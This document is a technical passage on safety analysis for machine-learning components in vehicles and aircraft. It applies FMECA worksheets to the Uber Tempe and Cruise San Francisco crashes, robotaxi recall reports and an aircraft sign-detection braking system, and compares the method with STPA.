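The log shows that radar detected the pedestrian when the car was 107 m away, and that Uber's system tracked something at her position until the impact. Two months after the crash, *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) wrongly assumed that the system had been unable to detect her, and tested object detectors on the dashcam video. The video was a poor record of the conditions, since investigators who visited the road at night found it much better lit than it looks in the recording.

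The car detected the object but had no usable forecast of where it was going. An analyst who entered "missed detection" would look for remedies such as better sensors or a lower detection threshold, and neither would have helped. At least three functions contributed to the failure, and each needs its own row. In the illustrative table below, each stage counts as the level above the stage that feeds it, as in the second version of the missed-vehicle worksheet.

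| Column | Classifier | Tracker | Path forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Labels each detected object | Supplies each object's speed and direction | Predicts where each object will go |
| Failure mode | Label keeps changing and is never "pedestrian" | Drops the object's history at each change | No crossing path for a person who is crossing |
| Cause | Not established | Design decision, triggered by the changing label | Missing history; goals that depend on the label |
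| Local effect | Same person appears as vehicle, other and bicycle | Object has a position but no direction | Object appears stationary or follows its lane |
| Next-higher effect | Tracker drops the history each time | No crossing path in the forecast | Planner does not react until 1.5 s before impact, then plans to steer into the gap she is walking towards |
| End effect | Collision with the pedestrian | Same | Same |
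| Failure detection method | None; system reported no fault | Same | Operator watches the road |
| Compensating provisions | Tracker could keep the history, but does not | Forecast could use position alone, but does not | Emergency braking, Volvo's braking, operator |
| Severity | I | I | I |
| Remarks | Needs a second failure | Same | Same |

The classifier made an error, but the tracker worked as specified. Under the single-failure rule, the analyst treats the tracker's loss of history as normal behaviour in the classifier's row, so the changing label passes straight through to the next level. The tracker still needs its own row, because a design defect counts as a cause of failure. Without that row, the obvious remedy would be a more accurate classifier. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, omits the tracker and summarises the crash as repeated misclassification, disabled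 emergency braking, an inattentive driver and weak oversight.

The car did not need the right label to brake, because a record of the object's positions would have shown it moving sideways across the road. But keeping that record might not have been enough. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for nearly all of that time the software forecast that the object would travel along the left lane. The software apparently gave more weight to the goal attached to the label than to the movement recorded so far.

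After the crash, Uber changed both functions. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because it included both changes along with better classification and other updates.

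The cause of the changing labels is less clear than many accounts suggest. The NTSB writes that the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But elsewhere it describes how the software handled people it had labelled as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so her location explains why the system assigned her no goal but probably does not explain the wrong label.

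### Safeguards that were absent or failed

Four compensating provisions could have broken the chain between the forecast and the collision.

| Provision | State at the time of the crash | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Held back for one second, then not used | Lower impact speed |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched off whenever Uber's system was driving | No collision, or a slow one |
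| Operator in the driver's seat | Looking down for five of the last six seconds | Car stops in time |
| Second operator | Removed in autumn 2017 | Earlier warning, or a more attentive driver |

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on *jerk*). Uber had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert told her to. After the delay, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If braking could only soften the impact, the car did not brake hard.

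The jerk limit may have mattered more than the delay, which has drawn much of the attention. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, braking from that moment within the jerk and deceleration limits would have lowered the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 50 or 55 km/h. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. An analyst who had written only "emergency braking" in the provisions column would have credited the car with much more protection than it had.

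Volvo's own system was a separate safeguard, but Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's because both sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same car model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

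By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had resolved the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority, so both systems could run together. Switching off the Volvo system would remove a compensating provision from every worksheet row that ends in a frontal collision, and the analyst would have to review all of those rows.

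That left the operator, whom Uber required to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She was instead streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. The lower figure is conservative by nearly a second. It comes from subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time of the actual impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The car needed about 21 m to stop from 71 km/h, a distance it would cover in little more than one second at that speed.

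The path-forecast row above lists the operator both as the way to detect the failure and as a way to compensate for it, so both entries fail if she looks away. Uber's system was designed to sound its alert only after the suppression period, so the alert did not provide an independent means of detection.

### How many failures did the crash need?

With an attentive operator, the changing label would probably not have led to a collision. The end effect therefore depends on a second failure, the operator's inattention, and the analyst has to record that dependence.

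The "double failure" mark would be correct for this car, but it could make the car look better protected than it was. The delayed braking, the jerk limit and the disabled Volvo system do not count as failures because all three worked as specified, so a car with every safeguard working except the operator and one other item would get the same mark. The provisions column has to show which protections were never available.

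The label also understates the likelihood of the second event, operator inattention, by suggesting that two unlikely events had to coincide. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, although it rarely checked video from the operator-facing cameras. If the 34% from this trip were typical, an operator would be looking down in about one in three emergencies. That is probably too high a value for the effect probability β, because many of her glances were short. Of the 23 in about the last three minutes, only seven lasted at least 3 seconds. Even a much lower value would make inattention a common failure.

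The two failures were not independent either. The NTSB cites research on *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. A better classifier would make wrong labels rarer but could also make the operator less likely to notice one. Multiplying the two probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance of both failures occurring together, as it would for a detector and a monitor affected by the same fog. The error could grow as the software improved.

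### Which entries needed hindsight?

In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and said that only its exact time and place could not have been foreseen. The worksheet entries allow a more detailed check of this claim.

| Entry | Available before the crash? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People cross away from crosswalks | Yes | Uber trained its operators for this, and they met such pedestrians on test drives |
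| Tracker drops the history when the label changes | Yes | Software design |
| "Other" objects count as stationary | Yes | Software design |
| Emergency braking is delayed and limited | Yes | Software design |
| Volvo's braking is off | Yes | Agreement between Uber and Volvo |
| Operator looks at a phone | Yes | Uber's own disciplinary records |
| Labels keep changing for several seconds | Perhaps | Tests or a search of earlier logs |
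| Car plans to steer into the pedestrian's path | Only as a general possibility | Crash log |
| All of these coincide | Not as a specific sequence | Crash log |

An analyst could have written most of the entries before the crash, but ranking them correctly would have been harder. The tracker's row looks harmless on its own, because the software had a new forecast within 0.1 to 0.3 seconds of a single label change. The failure becomes dangerous when the label keeps changing, just as a missed vehicle becomes dangerous when the misses continue for long enough. An analyst without data on how long labels stayed unstable could reasonably have given the row a low probability.

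Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and engineers could have looked for those data by searching the logs for objects whose labels changed repeatedly. The search might have found few people pushing bicycles across the road at night, but it would have shown whether unstable labels were an occasional or a regular problem. Landsberg is therefore right about the factors behind the crash, but his statement makes it sound easier than it was to foresee that they would combine this way.

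### The probable cause and the limits of the worksheet

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- ineffective oversight of the operators;
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.

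It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

This nearly reverses the order of the worksheet, where the software's faults have their own rows and the operator is an entry in the provisions column. The contributing factors leave out the driving system altogether, as the website Visual Expert objects, but the system's faults do appear among the report's findings. The NTSB expected a system under development to have such faults, and criticised Uber for not managing the risk with enough layers of protection.

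An analyst can bring the worksheet closer to these conclusions by listing the operator as an item. The failure mode would be "does not watch the road", with the phone, complacency, solitary work and infrequent checks as causes. That row would cover the probable cause and two of the three factors at Uber. It would also point to remedies other than blaming the operator, such as the second operator and the attention-monitoring camera that Uber introduced afterwards. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use Tempe as one of two cases in *What's my role?* and warn that an operator can become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the blame for an AI system's outputs. An analyst who relies on "operator brakes" without estimating how often that will work makes this more likely.

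The remaining factor at Uber, inadequate risk assessment, does not fit naturally on the worksheet, because a FMECA is itself a risk assessment. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. Even a good worksheet from the technical team might not have reached anyone with the authority to restore the second operator. The worksheet can include the pedestrian's conduct as an operating condition, but state oversight falls outside any breakdown of the car into components.

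In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight accident-analysis methods to this crash. FMECA was not among them, but they found that fault trees and similar methods tend to search for faulty components and emphasise human error. They recommended AcciMap, a chart that links contributing factors at every level from equipment to government. AcciMap scored highly partly because several of the criteria came from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap. It can include Uber's management and the state of Arizona, but it explains a crash that has already happened, whereas an engineer could have filled in the tracker's row in an FMECA before the system was built.

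## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023, and later robotaxi recalls

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her for about 6 m. Unlike in the Tempe crash, some of the harm came after the impact, from a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to make a crash scene safer.

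In January 2024, Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told regulators, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached (Cruise, 2024). Cruise had hired both firms. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redactions hide most of the rules by which the software chose its response, so parts of the chain have to be inferred.

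### How the car misjudged the collision

The table follows Exponent's timeline, with zero as the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h; the Cruise car is in the next lane at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 s | Software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | Car begins to brake and steer right |
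| 0 s | Front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | Car stops |
| 1.83 s | Car sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Software registers a malfunction and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | Car stops for good |

After a crash, the software's collision detection subsystem determines what the car should do next. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, explains that this depends on who or what the car hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is.

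The subsystem locates an impact using the tracker's last positions for nearby objects, which come from lidar. The pedestrian was lying face down, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the subsystem recorded a side impact although the car had hit her head-on.

After a frontal impact, the software would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was meant to move the car to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in that lane, but the software's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not register this as a valid place to stop and the car drove on.

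A check on the car's own condition eventually stopped it. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and about four seconds into the manoeuvre the difference was large enough to count as a malfunction. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them. Unlike in Tempe, the software's classification of her made no difference at this stage, because after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

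### The chain as worksheet rows

The rows below are illustrative. Each stage again counts as the level above the stage that feeds it.

| Column | Object tracker | Collision detection | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Supplies the position of each nearby object | Locates an impact and chooses how the car stops | Labels the lane edges used to choose a stopping place |
| Operational mode | Moment of a collision | Just after a collision | Pulling over |
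| Failure mode | Wrong position for a person lying ahead | Frontal impact recorded as a side impact | Edge of the outermost lane mislabelled |
| Cause | Lidar picks up only a raised leg | Wrong position from the tracker | Not established |
| Local effect | Person appears to be beside the car | Pull-over chosen over emergency stop | Car's position does not count as a stopping place |
| Next-higher effect | Collision detection records a side impact | Car sets off with the pedestrian underneath | Car pulls over when it has no need to |
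| End effect | Car drags the pedestrian | Same | Same |
| Failure detection method | None | Wheel-speed check, after about 4 s | None |
| Compensating provisions | Camera view of her legs, but the software does not use it | Malfunction stop | None |
| Severity | I | I | I |
| Remarks | Also a likely reason for the late braking | Probably harmless here with a correct map | Harmless without the side-impact error |

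Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona who could watch the scene. According to a colleague's interview notes, one of them recalled seeing and hearing the bumps. But the second movement lasted only seven seconds, so an analyst could hardly count the remote staff as a compensating provision.

### An end effect after the collision

A worksheet that traced these failures only as far as "car hits pedestrian" would have no entry for the dragging, and its remedies would all concern earlier braking. An analyst could easily stop there, because the collision is already Category I and no later effect can raise the rating. Entering "after a collision" as a separate mode in the operational mode column can prevent this omission, since the analyst then has to consider what each item could do wrong once a collision has happened.

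The separate row also keeps the analyst from attributing the first impact to the collision detection subsystem, much as subtracting the fault-free crashes did in the camera experiment. It is less clear how far the car's other software could have prevented that impact. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but this is hard to reconcile with the firm's own figures. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent calculates that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. Software that started braking within about two seconds of the Nissan's impact would therefore have stopped the car in time. The conclusion holds better for human drivers, who by Exponent's estimates need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night,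 and then more than a second to stop.

The analysis is missing the prediction function. This function had forecast paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own. The FMECA should include a row for the failure mode "does not foresee that a crash between others may throw someone into the lane", with the robotaxi's first impact with the pedestrian as the end effect.

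Cruise's first public account left out the fact that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A statement drafted shortly after midnight said the car came to a complete stop immediately after the impact, which the drafters believed at the time. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, but the company did not mention it aloud there and relied on a video that poor internet connections interrupted. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead and blamed poor leadership and errors of judgement, among other things. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

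### A safeguard that carried the failure forward

Pulling over after a crash is a compensating provision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Most worksheets would list "car pulls over" in the provisions column as a reason for confidence. In San Francisco, a wrong position in the tracker led to further injury because the car pulled over.

The FMEA-MSR supplement distinguishes primary from mitigated effects, but it has no natural place for a response that makes the effect worse. Without the response, the car would have remained stationary with an injured person under it, which would have been less severe than what happened. An analyst who assumed that the "mitigated" effect must be milder, and took the severity rating from it, would have ranked the two effects in the wrong order.

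Emergency braking can also cause harm. In a March 2025 recall report, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a test vehicle whose software wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle approaching from behind. The vehicle braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into it. NHTSA concluded that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users (people not protected by a vehicle, such as pedestrians and riders). Three of the collisions caused injuries. Uber had delayed its emergency braking before the Tempe crash because it feared this kind of outcome.

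An FMECA should list every automatic safeguard as an item in its own row, with "acts when it should not" among the failure modes. MIL-STD-1629A comes close to requiring this because it has a rule on operators who respond wrongly to an abnormal signal, and in a driverless car the software is the operator.

### The objection from systems theory

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, and considered it impossible to assign a single root cause. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that methods such as FMECA handle accidents of this kind badly. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that components can each meet their specifications and still cause an accident through their interactions. FMECA traces effects from a failed component, so it can't include an accident in which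 no component failed.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, and it shut the engines down while the craft was still well above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors could give such a signal.

Leveson's alternative is *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They look for reasons a controller might act in one of these dangerous ways only after this step, and those reasons include an inaccurate model of the situation.

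One of the Cruise car's commands is "pull over", which is dangerous whenever somebody may be under the car or against it. That alone justifies requiring the car to establish that nobody is there before it moves, without the analyst having to think of a raised leg or a mislabelled map.

Engineers who use FMECA alongside STPA don't usually dispute that interactions matter, but they reply that a functional FMECA counts a wrong output as a failure mode even if nothing has broken, so it covers more than Leveson's criticism implies. They also need to rank failure modes by probability as well as severity, which STPA doesn't do. Cruise had to estimate such a probability for its recall, and calculated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of seeing such a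 collision that early would be about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and 39% at one per 10 million. The crash is therefore weak evidence for the more frequent end of the range.

The crash supports part of Leveson's objection. The tracker's wrong position and the map's wrong label are ordinary failure modes in a functional FMECA, whether or not Exponent counts them as faults. But the car followed its rules when it pulled over. Those rules let it move without checking underneath, and no list of wrong outputs would include that weakness.

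The single-failure rule makes matters worse. Suppose the analyst takes this exact scene, assumes that collision detection records a side impact, and leaves everything else working. The map is then correct, the car is already in the outermost lane, and it probably stays put. The row would read "no effect". To find the danger, the analyst has to move the car one lane to the left, where the side-impact error alone would send it off with the pedestrian underneath. The rule on the worst potential consequence does push an analyst to vary the scene in this way. So does the exception for safety items, which here brings the collision into the analysis. A careful analyst could therefore have reached the dragging by FMECA, but STPA gets there in fewer steps and depends less on someone picking the right scene. (Either method looks good when the analyst already knows how the story ends.)

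A recall from 2025 fits the objection better. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drove on too soon. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had long had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. When this method was combined with the older feature, the software could determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo doesn't state that the new predictions were less accurate, and its remedy concerned whether moving aside or staying put should take priority. A FMECA from before August would not have covered this failure unless somebody had reviewed the planner's rows when the prediction software changed.

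It is also uncertain whether Waymo had found the whole chain. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The NTSB is investigating similar incidents in Austin.

### Which effect levels the recall reports state

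Companies file recall reports on a standard form, which has fields for the defect, its cause, the safety risk and any warning. These fields correspond roughly to the failure mode, the cause, the end effect and the failure detection method on an FMECA worksheet. The form has no field for anything between the defect and the risk, so the next-higher effect appears only if the company chooses to describe it.

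The component involved varies across three recall reports. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns detection, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns prediction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes its defect to planning, detection or both.

| Entry | Zoox, person beside the car | Zoox, car in a driveway | Waymo, freeway construction zones |
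|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Stopped or below 0.5 m/s | Above 64 km/h | Freeway driving |
| Cause | Only restates the defect | Only restates the defect | Blank |
| Failure mode and local effect | Person lying next to the car goes undetected | Overconfident prediction that the other car will pull out | Zone not recognised "and/or" other hazards wrongly given priority |
| Next-higher effect | Car may set off | Planner relies on the prediction; car responds too late | Car enters the zone at speed |
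| End effect | Higher risk of injury | Higher risk of collision | Higher potential for collisions |
| Compensating provisions | Separate impact detection, which alerts remote staff | None stated | More remote assistance, added with the remedy |

The driveway report has the most complete chain of effects. In Las Vegas in April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway and stopped. The robotaxi's software predicted too confidently that the car would keep coming, and the planner chose a path based on that prediction. The robotaxi then couldn't avoid the car in time. No one was injured. Zoox doesn't explain why the prediction was so confident, which an analyst would need to know to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

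The report on people lying beside the car is the closest parallel to San Francisco. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell next to it, and the robotaxi began to move, though it did not touch the rider. Zoox cites a separate impact-detection system as one reason the risk is confined to low speeds. But the rider had just hit the car, and Zoox doesn't state whether the system registered the impact. The system's job is to alert remote staff for a closer look, so the car may have been free to move whether or not it did. An analyst would want to settle this before entering the system as a provision.

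Waymo's "and/or" combines two failure modes that belong on separate rows of the FMECA. If the software does not recognise a construction zone, the planner receives wrong information. The planner's priorities are at fault if the software recognises the zone but the car still steers into it to avoid something else. Waymo describes remedies for both and adds that cars will slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, though this safeguard depends on the same recognition that may have failed.

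Other reports by these two companies, and reports by other companies, generally give no more detail on causes. The cause field contains only "NR" ("not reported") in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, NHTSA's version of the San Francisco recall. Zoox left the field blank in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), about a car that drove into heavy smoke at a fire. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), on cars that crossed lane lines near intersections, is an exception. Zoox traced 62 such crossings to several causes, including wrong labels for double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. On an FMECA worksheet, these causes would be separate rows with the same effect on the vehicle.

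Waymo finished updating its cars for construction zones in late June 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. Waymo has since taken its cars off freeways and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It is still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June update may have missed a detection failure, a planning failure or something new. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because Waymo never separated the first two.

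## A sign detector in an aircraft emergency braking system

Waymo combined two failure modes in one entry by writing "and/or". An early safety analysis of an aircraft braking system contained a similar mix-up, which a later paper corrected. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs at airports. If a taxiing aircraft gets too close to an area it must not enter, such as a one-way taxiway or a road that crosses its path, the system can alert the pilots or apply the brakes.

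Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) carried out the first analysis in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, adapted the system, revised the analysis and worked out how well the network has to perform.

### From the camera to the cockpit and the brakes

The network examines one camera image at a time and reports whether it contains a No Entry sign. Simple confirmation logic then accepts a sign if at least six of twelve consecutive results are detections, in any order. The emergency braking controller receives this yes-or-no output and can send an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew, or a signal to the brakes. Pai analyses only the alert.

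The run is short because the system has little time to confirm a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the aircraft travels 46 m during a pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system has to detect signs from up to 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm one.

Alerting and braking therefore have different deadlines. If the logic confirms a sign only when the aircraft is 40 m away, the alert comes too late for that pilot, but automatic braking could still stop the aircraft. The analyst has to trace the same late output through the alerting function and the brake control separately.

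The levels are easier to define here than in the driving chain because the learned component is part of the braking system, which is part of the aircraft. The next-higher effect is whatever the braking system does wrong. The analyst still has to choose where the component ends, however. Dmitriev and colleagues placed the confirmation logic in the controller, so an unconfirmed sign was a controller failure. Pai considers the logic inseparable from sign detection and moved it into the learned component, which makes an unconfirmed sign a failure mode of that component even though the software behaves the same way.

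### Two opposite errors

The component can confirm a sign that is not there or fail to confirm one that is. The table traces both errors. The alert failures come from Pai's analysis, while the braking entries and most other details are illustrative.

| Column | False confirmation | Failure to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Sign-detection component | Sign-detection component |
| Operational mode | Taxiing, no sign ahead | Taxiing towards a No Entry sign |
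| Cause | False detections in six or more of twelve images | Misses in seven or more of twelve images |
| Local effect | Component reports a sign | Component reports no sign |
| Next-higher effect, alerting | Inadvertent alert | Missing alert |
| Next-higher effect, braking | System brakes without need | System does not brake |
| End effect | Crew distracted; aircraft may stop abruptly on the taxiway | Aircraft may enter a one-way taxiway or a road |
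| Failure detection method | Crew hear an alert but see no sign | None, unless the crew see the sign |
| Compensating provisions | Crew ignore the alert or override the brakes | Crew see the sign and brake |
| Severity, alerting only | Minor | Minor |

A single row for "detector malfunction" would have to list both an unnecessary alert and a missing alert as effects of the same failure. The crew can notice an unnecessary alert but not a missing one. The remedies also conflict, because requiring five detections instead of six would make the component miss fewer signs but confirm more that were not there. An analyst using a combined row could record that change as an improvement without noticing the increase in false confirmations.

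The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses five severity classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a minor failure as one that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. The alert failures are rated minor because pilots are responsible for spotting the signs themselves and the system is an extra layer of protection.

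MIL-STD-1629A would probably lead to a higher rating than "Minor". The system is a safety item, so the analyst has to include the condition that makes it necessary, in this case a crew that has overlooked the sign. The worst potential consequence of a missing alert is then an aircraft on a road, where it could hit a vehicle. The FAA lets the analyst assume that the crew can notice a problem and act, but also asks what would happen if they acted late or not at all. "Minor" seems slightly too low for an alert meant to help distracted pilots, especially if they come to rely on it.

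Automatic braking could be more serious than a false alert. A stop at 6 m/s² is hard enough to injure standing cabin crew, and the FAA includes possible injuries among its examples of a major failure. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, describes a version of a related sign detector that makes emergency stops but lets the pilot override them. An override would help if the aircraft stayed stationary for no reason, but it might come too late to prevent the jolt because the stop takes less than three seconds.

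The end effect also depends on who or what uses the output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three uses of such a detector, in increasing order of criticality: showing signs to the pilots, alerting them or braking in a dangerous situation, and supporting an aircraft that taxis by itself. A missed sign has the same local effect in all three, but in the third no pilot is required to watch for it.

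### A missing alert and a lost alert

The FAA counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures. An alerting system with no power has lost its function, while one that runs but alerts at the wrong time, or does not alert at a sign, has malfunctioned.

Dmitriev and colleagues defined two failure conditions for the alert, its loss without the crew's knowledge and its malfunction. They counted only inadvertent alerts as malfunctions, and in their fault tree they treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alert. Pai corrects this by counting missing alerts as malfunctions too, because an alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both working.

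The original mistake is understandable, since a crew approaching a sign hears nothing in either case. The differences lie in the causes, how long the failure lasts and what would reveal it, as in these illustrative entries:

| | Loss of the alert | Missing alert |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system | Not working | Working |
| Example of a cause | Controller loses power | Network misses a sign in fog |
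| Signs affected | Every sign until somebody repairs it | One sign, perhaps others in the same fog |
| What could reveal it | A self-test | Another source of information about the sign |
| Remedy | Backup power, a fault light | Better training data, a second detector |

A self-test would not detect a missed sign, because the network is still running and producing output on time. But if an analyst enters "loss of alert" as the next-higher effect, a self-test will look like a compensating provision. Analysts may make this mistake out of habit. The FAA notes that component FMEAs typically identify only the dominant failure modes, such as "loss of command signal", and warns that less obvious ones may matter too.

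A wrong next-higher effect can also give the component the wrong severity. This did not happen in the braking system, because both alert failures are minor. But the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), a standard for equipment that warns pilots when they are in danger of flying into the ground, gives different ratings to different failures. It rates loss of the function as minor. For two of the three classes of equipment, however, it rates a computer malfunction as major if the malfunction causes false warnings, misleading information or an unannounced loss of the function.

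If a learned component in a terrain warning system failed to recognise a ridge, the system would give no warning while appearing to work. An analyst who entered "loss of terrain warning" as the next-higher effect would find it rated minor and copy that rating to the component's row. The correct entry, "no warning while the system appears to work", would make the failure major. The minor rating would also give the component too lenient a reliability target, because the FAA requires major failures to be so rare that engineers do not expect one on every aircraft of a type.

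The terrain standard gives an unannounced loss the same rating as a false warning, so severity depends mainly on whether the crew know that they have no protection. In the 2024 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues, the crew were unaware of the loss. The original mistake of confusing this loss with a missing alert would therefore probably affect the columns for causes, detection and provisions more than the severity column.

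### Turning a wrong output into a declared loss

Engineers can use the difference between a loss and a malfunction to make a system safer. Dmitriev and colleagues' 2023 design runs two different networks side by side. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the two outputs. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if their boxes around it overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

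With the monitor, when one network is wrong, the next-higher effect is "no valid sign information" instead of a false or missing sign. The crew can allow for this if a cockpit alert announces it. On the worksheet, the monitor is a compensating provision that replaces a malfunction with an announced loss. Under the terrain standard, this would lower the rating from major to minor.

The same fog could still cause both networks to fail, as it could a car's detector and its monitor. The alert would then be missing, with no indication of the failure. Training the networks on separate data makes shared errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

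The monitor also blocks some correct outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They set the minimum at 0.32, which is fairly loose, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A higher minimum would catch more misplaced boxes but also block more correct outputs. They chose the value using simulator images, so it would need checking with a real camera.

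### From the aircraft down to the network

As with the stationary vehicle, engineers can also work back from the harm to the errors that each part is allowed to make. Pai starts with how often the alert is allowed to malfunction and derives a limit for each level below.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Alert malfunctions at most once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Learned component | Fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations |
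| Confirmation logic | Confirms a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images |
| Network | Misses the sign in at most 1 of 10 images |

The first limit follows from the minor rating. The second is the share of the permitted failures that the safety assessment allots to the component. To get from the component to the network, Pai treats each image as an independent trial in which the network misses the sign with probability *p*. The sign remains unconfirmed if the network misses it in seven or more images:

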